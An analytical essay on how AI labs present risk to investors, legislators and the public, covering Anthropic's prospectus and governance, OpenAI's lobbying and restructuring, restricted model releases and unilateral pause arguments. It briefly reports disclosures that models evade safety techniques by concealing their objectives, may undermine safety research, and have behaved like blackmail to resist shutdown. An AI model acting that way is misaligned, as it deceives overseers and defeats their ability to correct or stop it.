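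Nolan and Mowshowitz judge the prospectus by different standards. Nolan compares Anthropic with other companies that sell shares, which mostly warn about competition, regulation and the economy. According to Ortutay, risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 main pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for the rocket company SpaceX. Mowshowitz takes extinction seriously and judges the prospectus by how large he thinks the danger is, so he can find it mild even if it is extraordinary by Wall Street's standards.

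Some details favour Nolan. Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". It also says Claude does a growing share of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine. A company that only wanted to sound normal would have been tempted to leave these risks out.

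Other sentences support Mowshowitz. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that flaws in one model could pass to the next and compound in ways that are hard to detect. Anthropic concludes that its ability to deploy advanced and useful models "could be adversely affected", which is not what most people would worry about first.

The opposite suspicion is that labs exaggerate the danger to raise their share price. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that the labs' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that AI researchers outside the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. This is good evidence that nobody invented the warnings for the share sale,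 but it doesn't rule out that the sale has affected how Anthropic words them now.

### What securities law allows

Before Anthropic filed publicly, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the company's lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor. The State of AI, a website, argues that the legal setting makes the resulting disclosure more credible. Talking about extinction had carried little risk for Anthropic and had helped its brand, but the company can be liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus.

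Companies also have an incentive to disclose risks, because an investor who loses money to a disclosed risk has a weaker case in court than one who was never warned. Lawyers therefore prefer to warn too much, so a long list of risks is a poor measure of candour.

The law is stricter about presenting past events as mere possibilities. In 2018 Google found that a software bug had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, partly because warning that something "could" happen may mislead people when it already has. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to say when incidents have already happened. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that AI models, including its own, have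 behaved in ways resembling blackmail, sometimes in an attempt to resist a shutdown.

American securities law also limits what a company can tell one audience alone. Before a company files publicly, it can't promote its shares to the general public. When Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing in June, it kept to a short notice under Rule 135, with no price and no reasons to buy. A company may sound out large investors privately at this stage, but it must not tell them anything that conflicts with the prospectus. After the listing, if executives give analysts or shareholders important information in private, the company must publish it too, and at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate. Investors can also sue for fraud over a misleading essay or interview.

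In 2004, Google found it hard to keep what it told one audience separate from what it told another. Its founders gave an interview to Playboy, which the magazine published shortly before Google's shares went on sale. Google dealt with the resulting legal problem by adding the whole interview to its prospectus.

Readers do some of the same work without any legal power. Carpenter, who usually writes about politics, counted 135 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz published his reading two days after the filing. Altman told Fortune in September that OpenAI would wait until next year to sell shares while it focused on safety, as Choe (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures*. When OpenAI publishes its prospectus, it can expect readers to check whether investors get the same explanation.

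These laws protect investors, so they cover only what a reasonable investor would consider important. They don't require a company to explain what a disaster would do to people who own no shares. They also don't stop a lobbyist from privately telling a legislator's staff something the company would rather not publish.

### OpenAI's calls for regulation and its lobbying

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that government regulation would be critical, and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. In 2022, while the EU was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI had argued in a paper sent to European officials that GPT-3, one of its main language models at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The high-risk label would have brought strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. Time magazine reported on the paper in June 2023, after obtaining documents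 about OpenAI's lobbying through freedom of information requests. The draft of the act that the European Parliament approved that month didn't automatically apply the label to general-purpose models, though it gave their developers other duties.

These positions don't strictly contradict each other. Altman wanted licences for models above a high level of capability, and GPT-3 may well have been below it. He was also open about disliking the EU's draft. In May 2023 he said publicly that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply, though he took this back within days. But a senator listening to his call for regulation would have wanted to know what OpenAI had asked for in the largest AI law then under negotiation, so on this evidence OpenAI could be accused of leaving something out.

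In 2024, OpenAI had the chance to support a binding law, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed it in a letter that soon became public. He argued that it would slow innovation, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, replied that Altman kept calling for regulation but opposed it once lawmakers were considering an actual bill.

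Anthropic first asked legislators for changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to enforce the rules before any harm had happened. After legislators made some of these changes, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

If OpenAI opposed the state law only for the reason Kwon gave, that it was a state law, the company should have welcomed a federal law of similar strength. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that AI companies get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous", according to the Washington Post. That August, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed certain federal or European agreements. A preference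 for lighter rules explains more of this record than a preference for federal rules does.

Altman's 2025 testimony is close to the reverse of his 2023 proposal. He gave both in public to the same legislature, so he was changing his position rather than telling different audiences different things, and senators could ask him why he had changed it.

### Money in elections

The companies and their executives also spent money on American politics before the November 2026 elections. The amounts below come from donors' announcements, campaign filings and press reports up to February 2026, so the final totals may be higher.

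| Donor | Amount and purpose | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna | $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political action committee | One national policy that favours innovation, not a patchwork of state laws |
| Anthropic | $20 million to Public First Action | Safeguards and transparency, against better-funded opponents |
| Meta | About $65 million for state elections | Electing state politicians who support the AI industry |

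The Brockmans' gift to Leading the Future was personal, so it doesn't show what OpenAI as a company wanted. The group's other main backer was the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Leading the Future campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and a group linked to Public First Action spent money supporting him.

Brockman later signed the November 2026 proposal for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. He can want such an agreement and still oppose state laws without contradicting himself. One test of whether he wants it is whether the candidates he funds would vote to make the limits binding.

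Anthropic's gift fits its public support for regulation fairly well, and Meta's fits its public opposition to state rules. In October, however, someone leaked Anthropic's private draft of a federal AI bill. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the draft stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. Anthropic had said in February that it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress adopted stronger safeguards. The draft is consistent with that position if its federal safeguards were strong enough to make up for the lost state laws, which Mowshowitz doubts.

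### What private messages can reveal

Leaked drafts and official requests for documents show only a little of what is said in private. *Discursive framing in private and public communication* (Beelitz and Merkl-Davies, 2019) draws on more evidence, from another dangerous industry, nuclear power. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan while the British government was planning new reactors. The Guardian used a freedom of information request to obtain emails that civil servants exchanged with nuclear companies and their trade association in the six weeks after the disaster. Beelitz and Merkl-Davies compared 55 of these emails with 32 public documents from companies, politicians and the safety regulator.

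They found four themes in the emails that reappeared in the public documents and then in newspapers: Britain should avoid a knee-jerk reaction, it would learn lessons, its reactors were safe, and the revival of nuclear power should continue. The companies and officials sent 38 of the emails in the first week. In public, the government, the companies and the regulator appeared to reach similar conclusions independently, but the emails showed companies and officials working out a common line.

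The private and public messages matched in this case, so looking for contradictions between them would have missed the problem. Citizens who heard the same reassurance from several sources had reason to give it more weight than it deserved. For the same reason, when several AI labs warn about a patchwork of state laws in nearly the same words, it matters whether they arrived at the phrase separately. The similarity alone can't settle that, since companies with the same interests may well use the same argument.

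Beelitz and Merkl-Davies had earlier studied a nuclear company using only public material. In *Using Discourse to Restore Organisational Legitimacy* (2012), they followed the statements of chief executives at Vattenfall for six months after an incident at one of its German plants. They concluded that the executives adopted the language of listening to stakeholders to signal change while keeping things as they were. They may be right, but they had to infer that strategy from its results, whereas the emails later let them see people agreeing on a strategy.

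The emails have limits too. They came from government departments, so they don't include what the companies said internally. They also can't show that the coordination explains why Britain kept its nuclear programme while Germany gave up its own. Beelitz and Merkl-Davies note that Britain's government and nuclear industry had campaigned for nuclear power for years before the accident, which may have mattered more.

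In its launch announcement in December 2015, OpenAI said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work. Three weeks later its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk, then a co-founder and donor, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, for recruitment purposes. Musk agreed. The email is consistent with the announcement, because OpenAI did intend to publish at first. But researchers deciding whether to join would have wanted to know that the openness was temporary and partly meant to attract them. Messages from inside an AI lab usually come out through a lawsuit, and this email became public in 2024, when OpenAI released it to defend itself against one from Musk.

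## Compromises: company structures and restricted releases

A lab can set up an arrangement that investors, engineers and the public all have grounds to accept, instead of finding a different reason for each audience. Boltanski and Thévenot call this a compromise if people can defend it as good for everyone, and a private arrangement if it only suits those who made it. Labs have built such arrangements into their companies' legal structures. They have also released dangerous models to limited groups of users, as a middle course between selling a model to everyone and shelving it.

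### What a benefit corporation's directors must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization", according to a July 2026 ruling by the state's Court of Chancery quoted in *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026). *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from Gadinis. In 2022, Elon Musk offered so much more for Twitter than its directors' advisers thought it was worth that refusing would have breached the directors' duty, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed that concern against the money.

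Anthropic says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people "materially affected by our conduct", and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Judging by this wording, the duty combines market worth and civic worth without ranking them, as compromises typically do.

Delaware law gives the directors wide discretion. A court will normally accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal stake in it, and didn't choose something that no sensible person would approve. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors balance the competing interests, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, that was about 24,000 shares. Other people affected by the company's conduct, such as someone who caught a disease created using a model,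 can't sue on this ground and would have to rely on a shareholder to do so.

### Anthropic's share classes and its trust

Anthropic therefore added rules about who chooses the directors. It has five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
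| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The board has seven seats. According to Ortutay, the trust elects three directors by itself, and the other shareholders elect three more. If the founders agree, their single Class F share decides who fills the shareholders' three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. So when Anthropic says the trust elects a majority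 of the board, it is counting a director whom the founders can reject.

The founders' position is stronger than it was before the sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed four board seats for the trust, two for common shareholders and one for investors with preferred shares. Those investors have since lost their seat, and the founders' share now determines who fills a third seat.

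Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that new shares can't dilute the founders' 50.1% of the vote, and that the founders keep this control even after giving away 98% of their stock. If a majority of them can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the public's votes. The arrangement expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. In an early copy of the filing, quoted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic justifies the arrangement by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This sounds like inspired worth, because it rests on who the founders are and what they believe. But founders also keep control at companies with no particular mission. In 2025, 41% of companies that listed in the United States had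 more than one class of stock.

The trust is less common. Its trustees can't profit from their share or sell it, and Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. Of the four trustees in October, one ran a global health charity, one ran a national security think tank, one had chaired the Federal Reserve, and one taught physics at Harvard. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust can represent the public's interests as a judge might, but the public has no vote on who serves because trustees choose their own successors.

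Anthropic also put non-voting shares equal to about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the fund can give to charities or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. The second purpose is broad enough to include many uses that would mainly help Anthropic.

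### How the trust can end

Stockholders have been able to override the trust from the start. The lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, and called this a "failsafe" against the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that nobody outside the company knew how large the supermajority had to be. Bilanz reported that the terms were still secret on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus.

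For three years, the public had to trust a safeguard without knowing how easily someone could remove it. Anthropic disclosed the agreement when it wanted to sell shares. NPR reports that dissolving the trust currently requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights.

The agreement also limits who can enforce the trust. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), outside shareholders can sue only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's size, this probably means around $100 billion of stock. The trustees, the company and the founders' group can enforce the agreement without this stake, but they are also the parties most likely to have broken it.

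### OpenAI's settlement with two attorneys general

OpenAI, by contrast, began as a charity and had to accommodate investors. From 2019 it used what *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (2026), a law article, calls a capped-profit structure. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. To raise more money for computing, OpenAI wanted to offer investors ordinary shares, and in late 2024 it planned to end the non-profit's control of the business.

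The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it has its headquarters, could resist the plan because state law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI gave it up in May 2025 after talking to both. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion.

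The attorneys general set conditions before they agreed not to object. The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop a model's release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its structure.

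Musk, who had helped found and fund OpenAI, challenged its structure in court, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. In Boltanski and Thévenot's terms, he accused them of passing off a private arrangement as a public good. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control and now ran a competitor. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. OpenAI kept its structure, but the court never decided whether its leaders had broken their promise to the public.

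The law review survey *Developments — Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggested, before the restructuring, that OpenAI might already have drifted substantially from its original commitments, citing Altman's return after the non-profit's board dismissed him in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that OpenAI now works mainly as a business that earns money for a charitable parent, whereas Anthropic's business is supposed to pursue the mission directly. The distinction matters for safety because a foundation can give billions to medical research, which may benefit everybody, without making any model less dangerous.

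### Who could stop an unsafe but profitable release

Suppose each company has a model that would earn billions of dollars a year, and its safety staff can't rule out that the model would help someone start an epidemic.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide first whether to release a model. If they refuse, the company's structure protects them well. Outside shareholders can complain and sell their shares, but they can't replace the board.

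If the two officers approve the release, the board can overrule them. If the trust's three directors vote against the release and the three elected by the founders vote for it, the seventh director decides. If that director sides with the founders, the trust can't remove that director on its own. Gadinis told Ortutay that the trustees may be unable to remove a majority of the board and can't control everyday decisions.

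The trust has a direct veto in one case. Sharma notes that the trust and the board must both approve Anthropic's risk report if the argument for proceeding relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. That claim is one of the most tempting excuses for a release. However, the veto applies only if someone decides that the argument relies "heavily" on it, and management writes the report.

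OpenAI's leaders decide whether to release a model after hearing from their Safety Advisory Group. If they approve the release, the foundation's safety committee can stop it. Company directors who favored a release for financial reasons would break the rule that they consider only the mission. On paper, these checks are stronger than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's directors may balance safety against profit and its trustees usually have to act through other people.

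OpenAI's governance safeguards depend on people who may not want to use them. At the time of the restructuring, most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in a dispute they would largely have been overruling themselves. The foundation also has a large financial interest in the company. A delay that lowered the share price by 1% would have cost it about $1.3 billion, whereas a similar fall at Anthropic would have cost that company's trustees nothing. Directors could also avoid the strict rule by treating a release as a product decision rather than a safety question.

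Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, told NPR that in a fight over whether to delay a model by a couple of months, Anthropic's founders and employees could ally against the trust and "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees to overrule the trust. They would have a financial reason to do so. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. If a delay cut the share price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2 million.

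The founders must be unanimous, so any one of them can save the trust by refusing, which partly answers Tallarita. A shareholder vote at a listed company also takes weeks and attracts attention, so it would be a poor way to release a model quickly. But the founders may never need to hold the vote, because trustees who know they can lose their powers might back down earlier, and this would look like agreement from outside. The trust's survival is therefore weak evidence that it is independent.

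The evidence would be stronger if it included a case in which the trust's directors made Anthropic give up money its founders wanted to earn. If no such case emerges, critics can reasonably call the structure a private arrangement among founders, staff and investors. They could say the same of OpenAI's structure if its safety committee never stops or changes a release.

### GPT-2 and release in stages

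Restricted releases are older than either company's present structure. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam, impersonation and false news. It released larger versions in May and August, and in November the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Meanwhile, OpenAI and outside researchers looked for misuse and tested how convincing people found the text. OpenAI reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

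The schedule had both industrial and civic justifications. Researchers could measure the effects of one version before OpenAI released the next, and everyone else had time to prepare. Money mattered less than it would later because OpenAI gave the model away. Critics still called the announcement a publicity stunt, and other researchers complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have.

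In August 2019, before OpenAI had finished releasing GPT-2 in stages, two young researchers published their own version of the full model, which they estimated had cost about $50,000 in computing. A lab that holds back a model can only delay the danger until someone else builds an equivalent, so it needs to say what people should do with the time. OpenAI suggested little at the time beyond studying the problem.

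### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a clearer answer in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. If its maintainers could use the model first, they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. It named 11 outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. About 40 more organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Participants could use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic asked them to share what they learned. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they paid five times the price of Anthropic's best public model at the time.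 It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

Anthropic's safety framework did not require any of this. The company said in the system card that its decision not to make the model generally available did not stem from the framework. The decision was a judgement, so Anthropic had to defend it without pointing to a threshold.

Anthropic gave different audiences different parts of that defence. It gave security engineers test results and technical descriptions of the flaws, which are industrial evidence. It stressed to the public and governments that defenders everywhere needed a head start, which is a civic reason. Investors heard about the cost six months later in the prospectus, where the founders write that they held back their most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors", as Gadinis quotes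 them. These accounts are compatible. The one for investors presents lost sales as evidence that the company can be trusted, which is also its selling point.

The definition of a compromise implies that outsiders should be able to examine whether the programme served people who weren't part of it. When Google fixes a flaw in its browser, the fix also protects users who have never heard of Anthropic. The Linux Foundation's place on the list also supports the civic claim, because nearly everyone depends on Linux and few people pay for it.

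Other facts make the release look more like a private arrangement. Amazon and Google own part of Anthropic and sell it computing power. The 11 named partners are all headquartered in the United States, although hospitals and banks in other countries face the same attacks. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published criteria that would let an excluded company check whether it qualified. None of this proves favouritism, since Amazon and Google would be on almost any list of companies that run important software, but Anthropic can't easily refute the charge without published criteria.

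The restriction was also less secure than it sounded. Bloomberg reported in April that a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to the model through a contractor's systems. They apparently did no serious damage, but a list of approved organisations offers little protection if outsiders can get in through a supplier.

### Safety, marketing or a shortage of computing power

Anthropic said it restricted the model because the model was dangerous. Critics have suggested that it did so for marketing or because it was short of computing power. These three explanations lead to different predictions.

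Independent tests by the UK's AI Security Institute also found Mythos Preview dangerous, which supports Anthropic's explanation. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

Altman called the announcement fear-based marketing. If he was right, the model should have been less exceptional than Anthropic suggested. AISLE, a security company, found that small, freely available models could spot several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised when given the relevant code. This weakens the claim that only Mythos Preview could recognise them. But AISLE had chosen the code for the models, and most of the work in finding a flaw is locating the right few lines among millions. The marketing explanation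 also doesn't exclude the safety one, since an accurate warning can still bring in customers.

The third explanation, which OpenAI gave its investors, is that Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve Mythos to everyone. A company short of capacity might charge a lot and admit few customers, and Anthropic did both. The $100 million in free use is only weak evidence against this explanation. A company short of capacity has little reason to give it away, but the amount is small compared with Anthropic's revenue.

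The timing of the later release doesn't show which explanation is right either. When Fable 5 went on sale in June, Anthropic had new guardrails in place, but it had also agreed in May to rent a large amount of computing capacity from SpaceX. Anthropic's internal forecasts from April would be more informative. If they showed enough capacity for a general release, the founders' statement that they gave up substantial revenue would be well supported. If they didn't, the restriction may still have been wise, but it would have cost Anthropic much less than investors might assume.

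Safety and computing are also hard to separate because Anthropic treats safety as one of the uses for its computing power. In the filing quoted by Ya Libnan, the company says it chose not to develop image and video models "in order to direct our compute toward our research and safety priorities".

### OpenAI's alternative

A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests about security, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Individuals could verify their identity, and companies could apply for their teams. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of people and hundreds of teams. It argued that a lab should use clear criteria to decide who gets to defend themselves, rather than choosing by hand.

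This is easier to defend on civic grounds than choosing partners, because a small company in Portugal can qualify under the same rule as a bank in New York. It also suits OpenAI commercially, since a larger programme means more customers. But it also makes misuse of the model more likely. Suppose each approved account has a one in 10,000 chance of belonging to an attacker or falling into an attacker's hands. The chance of this happening at least once is about 0.5% with 50 accounts and about 39% with 5,000.

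So the best choice depends partly on how dangerous the model is. OpenAI's wide access made sense for a model that only somewhat improved on what attackers already had, but even 50 accounts may be too many for a model that can break into most systems by itself.

### What makes these arrangements last

A compromise lasts longer if someone who doesn't gain from breaking it can block the breach. Anthropic's trustees meet that condition better than OpenAI's foundation, but their independence helps only if they know what the company is doing. Gadinis thinks Anthropic's weak point is monitoring. The company warns in its prospectus that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. KSL reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris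 Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both, so they don't owe their seats to the founders, but they depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when something has gone wrong, unless outside evaluators can report to them directly.

Published criteria help because they give people who lose out specific grounds for complaint. A bank that OpenAI turns away can argue that it met the requirements, while one missing from Anthropic's list can only say that it should have been included. The same applies inside a company, where Sharma wants boards to specify in advance who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what has to change before work resumes and who may override it. Anyone who overrides a pause, including the chief executive, should have to record the reasons before the release.

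Outsiders also need to see what the arrangement costs. Sharma suggests that finance chiefs work out the effect of a 90-day delay before a launch, including computing bills, customers' contracts and staff pay. The figure might be large for Anthropic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so a long delay could cost Anthropic investment as well as sales. In their letter, the founders say only that holding back a model cost "substantial revenue". If Anthropic published the amount and the forecast behind it, investors could check whether the company had given up revenue by choice or merely lacked the computers. But the figure would also show founders and employees how much they would gain by overruling the trust.

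## When rivals do not slow down: promises to pause

A board that has the power to stop a release may decline to use it because competitors would carry on. AI labs have argued along these lines for years, and several have written the idea into their safety frameworks. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. If one lab stopped, others would still build the technology.
2. Less careful developers would then take the lead.
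3. So a careful lab should continue until all the labs stop together.

The argument is worded as an appeal to the public good, since the careful lab says it continues for everyone's sake. But it starts from a prediction about competitors that would also persuade an investor who cares only about market share. This is one reason critics distrust the argument even when they accept its facts.

### Whether stopping alone would help

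If one lab paused, its rivals would plausibly carry on. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's remark that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Investors also have a lot at stake. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) linked roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI.

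But the labs need the stronger claim that the others would carry on just as fast. Amodei concedes in his second essay on pacing that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If a leader speeds up its rivals, they would presumably slow down a little when it stopped.

Whether a less careful developer would take the lead when a lab drops out depends on who comes next. The new leader is less careful by definition if the most careful lab drops out, and more careful if the least careful lab does.

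The table gives invented chances of a catastrophe when a careful lab faces a single rival.

| The rival | Both continue | Only the careful lab pauses | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less careful, and keeps up its speed | 10% | 12% | 4% |
| About as careful, and slows down when nobody is chasing it | 10% | 8% | 4% |

If a reckless rival is certain to continue, a careful lab makes everyone safer by continuing too. If the rival is equally careful, the lab would make everyone safer by pausing, even alone. Continuing is probably more profitable in both cases, so the lab has a motive to describe any rival as reckless. When two equally careful labs describe each other this way and continue, the risk stays at 10%, although either could have lowered it to 8% by pausing, and each can blame the other.

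Even a reckless rival might follow if the careful lab paused. If the rival follows with probability *p*, the risk from pausing is (12 − 8*p*)%, which is below 10% when *p* is above 1/4.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a type of pause that requires less optimism about rivals. The lab stops capabilities research, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. Suppose a failed pause of this type raises the risk only to 10.5%, because the lab soon rejoins the race. Pausing is then worthwhile if the rival has more than about a one in 13 chance of following. Irving's practical concern is that the lab would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

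Irving was replying to *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which argues against the view that a careful lab must stop whatever the others do. Alexander would prefer a global pause. If that proves impossible, he wants the labs that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest lab that does not take it seriously. They would use the time for alignment research with the most advanced models, and release at the last possible moment. A lab that had already quit would have no lead to use this way. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one without a global pause.

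I think this argument is better than the usual one because it obliges the lab to slow down at some point, and outsiders can ask when. It also depends on whether the lab's lead, which might be a few months, is long enough for the safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which is longer than any lab's lead. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, negotiate an international deal, and resume slowly only if the negotiations fail.

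Waiting for all labs to pause together makes sense only if a joint pause is possible. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warned that the law might deter labs even from joint safety testing. After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, Felstead (2026) pointed to the same obstacle in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

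*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to get several labs to stop when a model turns out to be dangerous. The public could put pressure on each developer, the developers could agree to stop, they could hire one auditor and all stop if any model failed its tests, or a law could require them to stop. A legal requirement would avoid the competition-law problem, and so would a pause by a single company, which needs nobody's agreement. A lab that says it is waiting for a joint pause should therefore be able to show what it is doing to get one, such as supporting a particular bill.

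### How rivals entered the safety frameworks

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, made little allowance for competitors. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its safety procedures. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, but said it would consult governments first.

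In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, since its models would add little to the danger. It promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Google DeepMind's clause is broader. In the February 2025 version of its framework, the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It reasoned that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant lab uses them. That reasoning is fair for theft, because a thief who can't steal one lab's model can look for an equally capable one with worse protection. It is a poor reason to be less careful about losing control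 of a model, because a lab that keeps its own model from escaping removes one danger whatever other labs do.

OpenAI followed in April 2025, saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

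These conditions prevent a lab from weakening its safeguards in secret, but several labs with the same clause could still weaken theirs one after another. Suppose three labs' safeguards score 80, 70 and 40 out of 100. The second lab drops to 50, arguing that the weakest lab already causes most of the danger. The first lab then drops to 60 on the same grounds. Each still has stronger safeguards than the lab below it and can say it added little to the existing risk.

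Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, objects more generally that the frameworks let developers decide which risks are tolerable. He cites an international standard that defines tolerable risk by society's current values. A lab that adjusts its safeguards to a competitor's is instead letting the competitor's choices determine which risks it tolerates.

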